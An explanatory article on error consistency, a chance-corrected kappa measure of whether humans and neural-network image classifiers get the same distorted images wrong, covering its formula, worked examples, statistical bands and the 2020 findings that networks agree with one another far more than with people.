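# Error consistency between neural networks and humans on out-of-distribution images

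## How people and networks were compared on distorted images before 2020

Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same images wrong. An observer may be a person or a computer program that names what a picture shows. The measure counts only the overlap beyond what the two observers' accuracies would produce anyway. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* to compare neural networks with people. Over the previous decade, researchers had compared the two mostly by counting correct answers, and the paper took its images, laboratory procedure and several of its questions from that work.

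An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of a picture, scores every category on a fixed list, and answers with the highest-scoring one. Most classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 narrow classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. The usual design in the 2010s was the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns and combines these, layer by layer, into larger ones. The vision transformer, a later design, instead cuts the image into patches and computes at each layer how much information each patch should take from every other patch.

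An image is out-of-distribution for a model when it differs systematically from the model's training images, for example because it is noisy or reduced to an outline. A noisy photograph is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on clean photographs, but not for one whose training included that noise.

### The laboratory trial

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) describes in full the procedure behind most of the human data. A trial is one showing of one image to one observer, human or network, scored right or wrong. In a human trial, a person sits in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest and looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds. The image then appears for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise for another 200. Next, a grid of sixteen icons appears for 1.5 seconds, and the person clicks on one. Five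 icons stand for animals (dog, cat, bear, bird and elephant), five for vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six for other objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). If the person clicks more than once, the last click counts. Failing to click, which happened in about 2% of trials, counts as an error. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

Later stages of the human visual system send signals back to earlier ones, whereas a standard network processes an image in a single forward pass. The short exposure and the noise mask make the comparison closer by limiting this feedback as much as is possible without invasive methods. The human scores therefore reflect only a brief look at each image, and probably understate how well people could do with a few seconds.

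Each experiment typically tested three to ten people on up to 1,280 images each, and 1,280 images take 47 minutes. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), which later collected a larger dataset in the same way, defends testing few people on many images in a laboratory over crowdsourcing online, because a laboratory lets researchers control timing exactly, calibrate the screen, fix the viewing distance and test people's eyesight.

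A network trained on ImageNet has no "dog" category, only categories for more than a hundred breeds. To get its answer on the same sixteen-way choice, the experimenters sort the 1,000 ImageNet classes under the sixteen headings using WordNet, a database of English that records which things are kinds of which. They discard classes that fit no heading, combine the probabilities under each heading, and take the heading with the highest result as the network's answer. In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues added the probabilities. Adding favors a heading with a hundred classes over one with two or three, so Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann averaged them instead.

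### Ways of altering an image

Some distortions come in several strengths. For uniform noise, the experimenters convert a photograph to greyscale, cut its contrast to 30%, and add a random amount to each pixel, drawn from a range that they widen step by step. Contrast reduction pulls all pixels towards mid-grey, leaving as little as 1% of the original contrast. Low-pass filtering blurs the image, and high-pass filtering subtracts a blurred copy from it, leaving only the fine detail. An image can be described mathematically as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. Phase noise shifts each wave sideways by a random amount without changing its strength, so the waves no longer line up into contours. The "eidolon" distortions, named after a piece of software, displace parts of the picture over a chosen distance, and some versions keep small neighbourhoods intact while disrupting the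 overall structure.

Other alterations completely remove or replace one kind of information. A silhouette shows the object in solid black on a white background. An edge image is the output of a standard edge detector and looks like a line drawing; later work added real sketches. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the textures of another, to make stylized and cue-conflict images. A stylized image keeps the layout of a photograph but has the textures of a painting. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin.

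### What the accuracy comparisons found

The 2018 distortion study tested people and three convolutional networks of the time (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on twelve kinds of image alteration, with 82,880 human trials in all. People and networks were about equally accurate on greyscale images and images with inverted colours. People were more accurate on all the other alterations, by a little for low contrast and phase noise and by a lot for uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and the eidolons. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from the undistorted versions, which should have helped them, if anything.

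Training networks on distorted images improved their accuracy, but the gains carried over poorly to other distortions. Networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch on a single distortion beat people on that distortion, usually by a wide margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, stayed near chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Training on eight distortions at once did not help with the one left out. Accuracy on that distortion was 11 to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network that had trained on it. People coped with these distortions even though most were new to them too, at least in this exact form.

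The texture study suggested that part of the gap came from the networks' reliance on texture. It collected 48,560 trials from 97 people. People and four networks classified plain and greyscale objects almost perfectly. The networks fell behind people on silhouettes and further behind on edge images, which have almost no texture. In the per-observer accuracies that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann later published for these images, ten people averaged about 87% on the edge images, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 14%.

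A network may score low on line drawings because it depends on texture, or because it breaks down on any picture so unlike a photograph. The cue-conflict images were meant to separate these possibilities, since they are full of natural-looking texture and have two defensible answers, the shape and the texture. Geirhos and colleagues told people that there was no right or wrong answer, then computed what is now called shape bias, which is the share of shape answers among all answers that name either the shape or the texture. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks had a texture bias. Even people told to ignore the shape and click on the texture often chose the shape.

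Shape bias leaves out every answer that names neither object. People and networks both gave many such answers, because the automatic repainting made some images hard to recognise. The networks' texture bias was weaker when the experimenters instead filled one object's silhouette with another object's texture.

Training on ImageNet did little to make networks learn shape, because local texture was often enough to identify the class. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline, had the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for the unrestricted network. When both networks were trained and tested on a stylized copy of ImageNet, in which texture no longer predicts the class, the restricted network fell to 10.0% and the unrestricted one to 79.0%. Training on the stylized images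 also raised the unrestricted network's shape bias from 22% to 81% and made it more accurate under nearly every distortion except blur. The bias toward texture therefore came from the training data rather than the architecture.

### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose a network and a person each get 80 of 100 noisy images right. They may have missed the same 20 images, which would suggest that they find the same things difficult, or two sets of 20 with no image in common, which would suggest that they do the task quite differently. Neither accuracy nor shape bias distinguishes these cases, because both are totals over many images.

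In 1964 the psychologist David Green, writing about how consistently people detect faint sounds, argued that a theory of perception should predict the response to each single stimulus. He called this "molecular" psychophysics, as opposed to "molar" psychophysics, which deals in averages. As Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann recount, he also expected accuracy to stop being a good measure once models of perception became good enough. By the late 2010s this had happened on clean photographs, where people and networks both scored near the maximum.

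The 2018 study examined errors as well as accuracy, but only in aggregate. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost everything, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the sixteen categories. This shows that people and the network made different kinds of errors, but not whether they got the same images wrong. The human data could not be reused to find out, because each person had seen a different random selection of images.

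Two earlier groups had compared people and networks on individual images. Jonas Kubilius, Stefania Bracci and Hans Op de Beeck (2016) tested recognition by shape and concluded that networks learn something like human shape perception, which is in tension with the texture results. Rishi Rajalingham and colleagues (2018) compared people, monkeys and networks on a large scale. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann considered both comparisons incomplete because the two groups pooled the human responses first. Pooling reduces the responses to each image to a success rate. If half the people recognise an image, its rate is 0.5, with no record of who failed on it or what else they failed on. Pooled data therefore can't show how well a network matches a person compared with how well one person matches another.

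Another problem with the 2016 comparison is that its score rises automatically with accuracy. Two observers who are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never get the same image wrong. Without a correction for this, a more accurate network will look more human regardless of which images it gets wrong.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) corrected for chance agreement, but they compared only networks, not people. They wanted to explain why years of tuning models against the ImageNet test images had not led to more overfitting. They argued that the models were so similar that testing another one added little risk. For each of the 2,145 pairs among 66 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to much deeper later networks, they calculated the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. The average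 was 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if networks with the same accuracies made errors independently.

All 66 classifiers were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%. Their average accuracy was 75.6%, and 66 independent classifiers with that accuracy would all be right on about one image in a hundred million.

Some of this overlap in errors is unsurprising, because images differ in difficulty and a clear photograph of a common object is easy for any competent classifier. Mania and colleagues considered the simplest version of that explanation, in which some images are easy for every model and the models err independently on the rest. It did not quite fit, because the models' errors were also correlated on the harder images.

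They found the same thing on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, where twenty networks from an automated search for good designs averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of images. Independent errors would give about 93.8% agreement. The excess is less than four points, compared with 23 on ImageNet, but at such high accuracy the largest possible excess was only about six points. Dividing the excess by the largest possible excess gives roughly 60% for both datasets, and error consistency uses this same division.

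Mania and colleagues did not explain why the models were so similar. They also used only ordinary images and had no human answers to compare with the networks', so they could not tell from their counts whether the images that every network got wrong were also hard for people or hard only for networks.

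## Error consistency: agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) mark every answer as right or wrong, then calculate error consistency from how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image.

### The formula

Observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement, c_exp, is the observed agreement to expect from two independent observers, for whom success or failure by one on an image gives no information about the other. If their accuracies are p1 and p2, independent observers are both right on a share p1·p2 of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Adding the two gives

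c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Error consistency, written with the Greek letter kappa, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance. The denominator is the largest value the numerator can take, because agreement cannot exceed 100%.

A κ of 1 means that both observers got exactly the same images right and wrong. At 0, they agree as often as independent observers with the same accuracies would. Below 0, they agree less often than that, so each tends to succeed where the other fails. κ can reach its minimum of −1 only if each observer is right on exactly half the images and they are never right on the same one. More accurate observers must both be right on some of the same images, so their lowest possible κ is closer to 0.

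If neither observer ever errs, the formula divides zero by zero and κ is undefined. If only one of them is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images on which no observer is perfect or merely guessing. Both observers must also see the same images, but the order can differ. For people, a different random order is better. Two people who saw the images in the same order might both tire and make more errors towards the end, and those errors would overlap for a reason unrelated to how they recognise objects.

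### One accuracy, two values of κ

Suppose two pairs of observers see 160 images, and each observer classifies 120 correctly. Chance agreement is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, or 100 of the 160 images, with 90 shared successes and 10 shared errors. Both observers are wrong on the same 30 images in Pair A, but on only 12 in Pair B.

| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
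|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent observers | 90 | 60 | 10 | 100/160 | 0 |
| Pair A | 110 | 20 | 30 | 140/160 | 0.67 |
| Pair B | 92 | 56 | 12 | 104/160 | 0.07 |

All of these observers score 75%, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. But the members of Pair A make most of their errors on the same images, while the errors of Pair B's members overlap only slightly more than those of two independent observers would. If each pair consisted of a network and a person, both networks would have human-level accuracy, but only Pair A's network would make errors resembling the person's.

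When accuracies match, as here, κ is the number of shared errors beyond chance divided by the maximum possible number beyond chance. Each observer makes 40 errors, of which about 10 would coincide by chance, so the maximum is 30. Pair A shares 20 more errors than chance, so its κ is 20/30, or 0.67. Pair B shares 2 more, so its κ is 2/30, or 0.07.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ as a rate of copying. Suppose one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a random fraction q of the images, and otherwise answers independently at the same accuracy. The two agree on every copied image and at the chance rate on the rest, so c_obs = q + (1 − q)·c_exp. Substituting this into the formula gives κ = q. Pair A's overlap is what we would expect if one member copied two results in three, and Pair B's if one member copied one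 in fifteen. The observers in these experiments don't really copy each other, but the comparison helps show what a given κ means. κ equals q exactly when the two accuracies match, or when the observer being copied is right on half the images. Otherwise, the difference in accuracy also affects κ.

### Which agreements count

c_obs counts shared successes as well as shared errors, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the name "error consistency" may sound imprecise. They keep it because people and networks are usually right on most images, so the few errors provide most of the evidence about how two observers differ. Once both accuracies are fixed, the number of shared errors determines the number of shared successes, so counting the successes adds no separate information. In the table, Pair A has 20 more shared errors than independent observers and also 20 more shared successes.

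Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a bear a dog and a network calls the same bear an oven, the trial counts as an agreement, just as it would if both had said "dog". Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) criticise the measure for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and conclude that it overestimates similarity. Their example is a pair of models that are always wrong in different ways, to which they assign a κ of 1. κ is actually undefined for that pair, another case of zero divided by zero. But the objection holds for two models that are wrong on nearly all images, make their errors on the same ones and give different wrong answers, because their κ can be 1.

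How much the omission matters depends on how often observers who fail together also give the same answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) provides an example in which the observers are runs of a single model. It tested six vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text, on following paths through a picture and reporting a sequence of eight colours. Each model saw the same 300 images three times. When two runs of one model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7 to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model. This is far more often than expected by chance, given the number of possible sequences, but in many joint failures the answers still differed. Some later studies therefore report misclassification agreement beside κ. For example, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses it to measure how often two people choose the same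 category when both are wrong.

### Why raw agreement and confusion matrices mislead

Without the correction for chance, agreement mostly reflects accuracy. The two observers mentioned earlier, who are each right on 95% of images and never wrong on the same one, agree on 90%. That is more than Pair A's 87.5%, although Pair A shares three-quarters of its errors. Chance agreement at 95% accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, so the two observers agree slightly less often than chance predicts, and their κ is −0.05.

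High agreement can mislead in the same way whenever one outcome is much more common than the other. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio describe people labelling sentences from a conversation as statements or requests for information. If 95% are statements, two people who agree on 90% of the labels agree less often than they would by chance.

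Confusion matrices fail instead because they combine all the images in a category. A confusion matrix is a table of true categories against answers, and each cell counts how often an observer gave that answer to that category. Unlike κ, it distinguishes calling a bear a dog from calling it an oven, but it doesn't show which bears were misjudged. Suppose a test contains ten bears, and a person and a network each call three of them dogs and the other seven bears. Their matrices have identical rows for bears whether they misjudged the same three pictures or six different ones. Pair A and Pair B could produce four identical confusion matrices. For this reason Geirhos and colleagues class comparisons of confusion matrices with the "molar" methods that Green had wanted to go beyond.

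### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen published the formula in 1960 for studies in which two raters sort the same cases into unordered categories, as when two clinicians diagnose the same patients. At the time, researchers were reporting the percentage of cases on which the raters agreed. According to John Uebersax, a health policy researcher, Cohen argued that they also needed to report the agreement expected if each rater assigned categories at random but used each one as often as they actually did. The statistic became popular well beyond psychology, and by 1999 it had numerous extensions, which Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues reviewed in *Beyond kappa*.

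Two coefficients older than Cohen's also correct agreement for chance, and the three differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. As Artstein and Poesio explain, a coefficient from 1954 called S assumes that random raters use every category equally often. With only two categories, right and wrong, this fixes chance agreement at 50%. The two observers at 95% accuracy who share no error would then score 0.8, which is far too high for observers who never err on the same image. William Scott's π, from 1955, estimates one set of frequencies from both raters together. Applied to right and wrong answers, it lowers the score whenever the observers differ in accuracy. Two observers with accuracies of 90% and 50% whose errors are independent would score about −0.19. Cohen's version gives each rater their own frequencies, which here are the accuracies p1 and p2, so the same two observers score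 0.

Geirhos and colleagues apply Cohen's kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong, rather than to the answers themselves, such as "bear" or "dog". Two accurate observers give the same answer to most images simply because both are right, which raises kappa on the answers even if the observers are independent. For two independent observers at 75% accuracy on sixteen equally common categories, with wrong answers spread evenly, kappa would be about 0.54 on the answers and 0 on the right and wrong marks. Using these marks also means that kappa no longer depends on the number of image categories.

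In Cohen's setting, the correct labels are often unknown, and researchers use agreement between raters to judge whether the labels are reliable enough to work with. Artstein and Poesio warn that two people who agree may simply share a prejudice. In image recognition, the experimenter knows what each picture shows, and error consistency is meant to detect shared prejudices.

### How much agreement luck can produce

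Two independent observers will rarely have a κ of exactly 0, because in 160 trials a few more or fewer errors than expected will coincide by chance. Geirhos and colleagues used simulations to find how far from 0 this could move κ. For a given pair of accuracies, the computer marks each observer's trials right or wrong at random and independently, using that observer's accuracy as the probability of a right mark, then calculates c_exp, c_obs and κ. They did this five times for every combination on a grid of 4,200 by 4,200 accuracies, for a total of 88.2 million simulated experiments. Two-thirds of the grid values lay in the top and bottom 15% of the accuracy range, where 1 − c_exp is small and κ varies widely. They then grouped the results by chance agreement, in steps of one percentage point, and found the range containing 95% of the simulated κ values in each group. An observed κ outside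 this range would be unusual for independent observers.

Geirhos and colleagues had two reasons not to use a textbook formula. First, the standard binomial interval for c_obs treats c_exp as known, although it is estimated from the same limited data. Second, Cohen's approximation for the uncertainty of κ was wrong, as a 1969 paper he co-wrote showed. Many publications still use it, they say.

For two observers at 75% accuracy, a standard approximation puts the band at about 0.16 on either side of 0 with 160 trials, or roughly 5 to 15 shared errors. Pair B's 12 shared errors are well inside the band, so there is no reason to think its members have anything in common, while Pair A is far outside. With 1,280 trials, the number in the cue-conflict experiment, the band shrinks to about 0.055 on either side, and a κ of 0.07 would fall outside it. This would be good evidence of some dependence between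 the observers, but the dependence would be just as weak as it is at the same κ with 160 trials.

Klein and colleagues later turned the same idea into a significance test for a single pair of observers. Their simulation also accounts for uncertainty in the observers' true accuracies, and counts how often independent observers produce a κ at least as far from 0 as the measured one. Neither procedure gives a margin of error for a κ clearly above chance; that requires a separate calculation.

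### From shared errors to shared strategies

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to find out whether people and networks recognise objects in the same way. They use "strategy" to mean the algorithm by which an observer gets from input to answer, and they distinguish it from the decision rule, which is only the pattern of which input gets which answer. They illustrate the difference with two sorting algorithms. Quicksort picks one item, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeats this within each part, while mergesort sorts small portions of the list and merges them. Both always produce the same sorted list, so their outputs can't show which one was used. A procedure that shuffles the list at random would usually leave it out of order, so its output would usually distinguish it from the other two.

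Shared errors are therefore necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. Two observers that fail on unrelated images are using different strategies, but observers can also fail on the same images for different reasons.

κ can be positive simply because some images are harder than others. Athreya and Malladi (2026) show this in *More Accurate, Less Human* by rewriting the formula. A model scores 1 for each image it gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong. The excess agreement, c_obs − c_exp, is exactly twice the covariance between these scores and the share of people who got each image right, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. So κ is positive whenever a model does better on the images that more people recognise. A person and a network might both fail to recognise an object cut off by the edge of the frame, for entirely different reasons, and this would still raise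 κ. Athreya and Malladi therefore say that agreement with human responses does not imply human-like mechanisms.

Goel and colleagues take from the 2020 paper the idea that shared mistakes can serve as a proxy for shared mechanisms, which is a stronger claim than the sorting example supports. It may be a useful working assumption, but it needs evidence other than κ.

Inferring different strategies from a low κ is safer, but it also needs a qualification. Geirhos and colleagues write that zero error consistency implies different strategies, which assumes that a strategy fails on the same images each time. But some human errors are accidents, such as missed clicks, and if two people with the same strategy made only accidental errors, their κ would be near 0. A model's errors can also vary between runs. In the path-following tests of *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, κ between runs of the same model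 on the same images ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, although the strategy had presumably not changed.

Because people make accidental errors, experimenters compare model–human κ with human–human κ rather than with 1. They calculate κ between the model and each person and average the results, then do the same for every pair of people. Accidental errors lower both averages, so they cannot fully explain a model's low agreement with people if people agree with one another well above chance. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that the human average is a reference point and not an upper limit. A model that fails on exactly the images that most people find hard could agree with each person better than people agree with one another, because individual lapses reduce agreement between people. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2020 fell far short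 of human–human agreement on most of their images.

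## Sixteen networks agree with one another and hardly with people

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen networks, all the convolutional classifiers then included in torchvision, a widely used software library. These were five versions of ResNet, four of VGG, three of DenseNet, two of SqueezeNet, AlexNet and Inception-v3. All sixteen were trained on the standard ImageNet photographs. A seventeenth network, CORnet-S, was compared separately. AlexNet dates from 2012 and CORnet-S from 2019, so the results cover only networks from that period and no vision transformers.

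The human answers came from the earlier laboratory studies. The texture study had tested ten people on each of three kinds of image, with 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 edge images and 160 silhouettes per person. Reviewers also wanted results for natural images, so Geirhos and colleagues added plain colour photographs from ImageNet. For these they had answers from only two people, both participants in the 2018 distortion study.

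Calculating κ requires marking every answer right or wrong. For cue-conflict images, only answers that matched the shape counted as right, so networks that rely on texture make many errors on these images.

### Agreement within each group

| Images | Average accuracy, people | Average accuracy, networks | Human–human κ | Model–model κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.33 | 0.63 |
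| Edge | 87% | 23% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Silhouette | 75% | 45% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Plain photographs | about 96% | about 96% | 0.37 | 0.43 |

For the three kinds of altered image, the accuracies in the table are averages of the figures that Geirhos and colleagues list for each person and network. (Their text puts the networks' average on silhouettes at 54%, but the sixteen figures they list average 45%.)

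Two networks agreed with each other more, on average, than two people did on all four kinds of image. The difference is small for plain photographs, where the human figure comes from a single pair of people. For the other three kinds, it is at least 0.19, while the margin of error on each average is at most 0.04.

Geirhos and colleagues write that this agreement surprised them, and similar architecture explains only a little of it. On edge images, two networks of the same family, such as two ResNets, agreed more on average than two from different families, but κ was high either way. The highest value, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Given their accuracies of 24% and 20%, they were both right or both wrong on about 93% of the images. Mania and colleagues had already found that networks agree closely on ordinary photographs,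 and these results show that they also do so on line drawings, which none of the networks had trained on.

People agreed with one another well beyond chance but far from perfectly, partly because their accuracies differed. On edge images, nine of the ten people scored between 81% and 96%, and the tenth scored 61%. Two people with different accuracies can't get exactly the same images right, so the highest κ the tenth person could have reached with any of the others ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, depending on the other person's score.

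### Agreement between networks and people

On cue-conflict images, κ with people averaged 0.068 for ResNet-50 and 0.080 for AlexNet, compared with 0.331 between two people. Values were also close to 0 on edge images. ResNet-50's cue-conflict average was still above chance, since a standard approximation for these accuracies and 1,280 trials puts the chance band at about 0.03 on either side of 0. One reviewer objected that the version Geirhos and colleagues submitted did not mention the above-chance values visible in its plots.

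Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. The networks' low accuracy also limits κ, as another reviewer suspected. If a person is right on 78% of images and a network on 18%, their κ cannot exceed about 0.12, no matter which images each gets wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether better networks make more human-like errors by fitting a straight line to κ against ImageNet accuracy, using every pairing of a network with a person. ImageNet accuracy explained 0.1% of the variation in κ on cue-conflict images and 0.3% on edge images, so there was almost no relation. AlexNet's errors were as similar to people's as those of networks with many times as many layers.

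On silhouettes there was a clear positive relation, which explained 25% of the variation. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a sign that the difference between people and networks is narrowing there. The relation may instead arise because accuracy limits how high κ can be, and the networks' accuracy on silhouettes ranged widely, from 24% for one version of SqueezeNet to 56% for ResNet-152. Compared with a person of average accuracy, the first could reach a κ of at most about 0.19, and the second about 0.59.

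On undistorted photographs the relation was negative and explained 21% of the variation, so better networks erred less like people. The evidence for this is weak, because few people were tested and the photographs came from the set on which the networks had trained. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, tested the effect of using training images on ten networks of various kinds. On undistorted photographs, the average κ between networks was 0.19 for training images and 0.33 for ImageNet images held back for testing. There was no such difference on noisy or blurred versions. They also found ambiguous labels on at least 74 of the 788 undistorted photographs that at least one person in the 2018 study had misclassified, so some of the human "errors" were reasonable answers.

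The finding that networks and people agree little on altered images has held up better than the result for plain images. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that even the best of 52 networks reached only about half the error consistency found between humans.

### CORnet-S

Among networks of the time, CORnet-S was the best candidate for making the same errors as people. Jonas Kubilius, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues had designed it in 2019 to resemble the brain. Unlike a standard network, it is recurrent, meaning that it feeds activity back and processes it again, as the visual cortex does. Its designers tested hundreds of architectures on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well their internal activity predicts the firing of neurons in primates looking at the same images. CORnet-S scored higher than any earlier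 network and also reproduced some of the timing of object recognition in monkeys. Its designers called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the chain of brain areas most involved in recognising objects.

On cue-conflict images, CORnet-S had an average κ of 0.066 with people, almost the same as ResNet-50's 0.068. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Any two people agreed with each other more than any person agreed with CORnet-S. CORnet-S also had a texture bias similar to ResNet-50's, and its accuracy fell in much the same way as ResNet-50's when noise, blur and other distortions grew stronger.

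Geirhos and colleagues also point out that AlexNet, at 0.080, did better than CORnet-S. The difference of 0.014 is weak evidence for ranking the two models. The 2025 analysis by Klein and colleagues concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that κ is too unstable to separate one model from another.

Many researchers had argued that models of human vision lacked a key component, recurrence. The CORnet-S result shows that a network with recurrence can still make nearly the same errors as one without it. A result from one network cannot establish that recurrence never matters, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open when it helps, citing evidence that it may be most useful for difficult images. The experiments may also have been poorly suited to detecting its effects, since the brief exposure and the noise mask limit feedback in the human visual system.

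A network can predict neural activity well but human errors badly. Across the networks that had a Brain-Score, Geirhos and colleagues found at most a weak relation between κ and any of the benchmark's six measures. A reviewer suggested that this may be because Brain-Score mostly assesses a network's intermediate activity, whereas κ depends only on its final answer. The same reviewer thought the submitted paper's criticism of CORnet-S was too adversarial, and Geirhos and colleagues rewrote it with Kubilius and Schrimpf. Brain-Score later adopted measures based on error consistency for its behavioural tests.

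### Networks trained towards shape

People go by shape and standard networks go by texture, which may explain why they disagree on cue-conflict images. After reviewers asked for networks with other training, Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation using networks from the texture study that had trained on different amounts of stylized images.

| Shape bias of the network | κ with people on cue-conflict images |
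|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

κ rose with shape bias and nearly tripled from the lowest to the highest. This is a much larger change than any the sixteen standard networks produced with better ImageNet accuracy, and it suggests that reliance on texture is a large part of why networks and people fail on different cue-conflict images.

But two things make the test less decisive. Only the shape counts as the right answer, so a network that names the shape more often is also more accurate, which raises the highest κ it can reach with a person. The rise from 0.066 to 0.195 therefore reflects both better accuracy and any change in which images the network got wrong. The stylized training images also closely resembled the test images, because style transfer produced both. A network trained on them was no longer seeing a wholly new kind of picture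 in the test.

Even with these advantages, the network with a shape bias of 81.4% reached only about 60% of the human–human value. People's shape bias is higher still, which might explain some of the remaining gap, but four networks are too few to extrapolate from.

### Pictures the networks had never seen

The reviewer who objected most strongly thought the comparison was unfair because people see outlines and silhouettes throughout their lives, while a network trained on ImageNet has never seen any. If the network scores 14% on line drawings, its answers may be meaningless, and there is little point in comparing them with a person's. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the reply but did not withdraw this objection.

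Geirhos and colleagues defend artificial images with examples of what such images have revealed. Neuroscientists learned much about the cells of the visual cortex by showing animals simple bars, and researchers discovered the networks' texture bias with pictures that nobody would see in ordinary life. Such tests are meant to reveal what an observer relies on when the usual cues are missing.

Both sides have a point. The data can support the claim that these networks don't recognise line drawings as people do, but they are weaker evidence about how the networks recognise ordinary photographs. The plain-image experiment was meant to help with that question, but it has the problems already described. Unfamiliarity alone also doesn't explain why the networks agree with one another. Even if their answers were meaningless, each network could have failed on different images. Instead, they mostly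 succeeded and failed on the same ones, which the reviewer also found interesting.

Shared response biases could produce some of that agreement. The 2018 study found that under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle". Two networks with this bias would both be right on nearly every bottle and wrong on nearly everything else, so their κ would be close to 1 even if neither extracted any information from the images. Either network's κ with a person would be low, because people spread their guesses over the categories.

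Another reviewer questioned whether different errors imply different strategies. People and networks might use much the same overall strategy but get different images wrong because of a minor difference early in processing, such as how they encode colour. Geirhos and colleagues use "strategy" to mean the whole algorithm, so by their definition such a difference would still make the strategies different.

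### How much of the difference is human noise

Part of the difference between the κ of 0.33 among people and 0.63 among networks may come from people's accidental errors. Someone who barely made out a picture once might miss it the next time, and this noise lowers κ between people. A trained network of the kind tested here gives the same answer to the same image every time, so two identical networks would have a κ of exactly 1.

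A simple model shows how noisy people's responses would need to be for noise alone to explain the disagreement. Suppose that each person has a fixed probability of recognising each image, and that chance decides the outcome on each showing. If a person sees all the images twice, the κ between the two showings, or self-κ, measures how repeatable their successes and failures are. For two people with equal accuracy and equal self-κ, dividing the κ between them by their self-κ removes the effect of noise. The result is the correlation between their underlying probabilities, which measures how far they find the same images hard.

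People's self-κ would have to be about 0.53 for the corrected human figure to match the networks' 0.63 on cue-conflict images. A person of average accuracy would then get roughly one image in six right on only one of two showings. This does not seem absurd when each image is shown for a fifth of a second. The required self-κ is about 0.60 for edge images and 0.72 for silhouettes. If people's self-κ is higher than these values, they really differ from one another more than these networks do.

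However, noise in human responses does not explain the networks' low agreement with people. It lowers human–human κ through both people but model–human κ through only one, so comparing the two makes the networks look slightly more human than they are. Even if people's self-κ were 0.53, removing the noise would raise ResNet-50's κ with people from 0.068 to only about 0.09, while human–human κ would rise from 0.33 to 0.63.

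One reviewer suggested testing networks that, like people, answer with some randomness. When Geirhos and colleagues sampled a portion of the networks' answers from the probabilities the networks had assigned to the categories, the κ between two networks fell only slightly. This addresses the suggestion only partly at best, because a network that assigns nearly all the probability to one category will almost always draw that category, so sampling adds little noise. The reviewer drew the same conclusion from the result and took it as another sign that the answers to such strange images might make no sense. A better test would make the networks' answers as random as people's, which requires knowing how often people repeat their own answers.

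Studies that have shown people the same pictures twice don't yet provide a self-κ, the error consistency between one person's two sets of answers. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, showed 25 people 600 photographs of household objects, each once for 50 milliseconds and once for 200. They found no evidence that people improved at the second showing. But that check compared only average accuracy, and the different exposure times would make a self-κ from the two showings hard to interpret.

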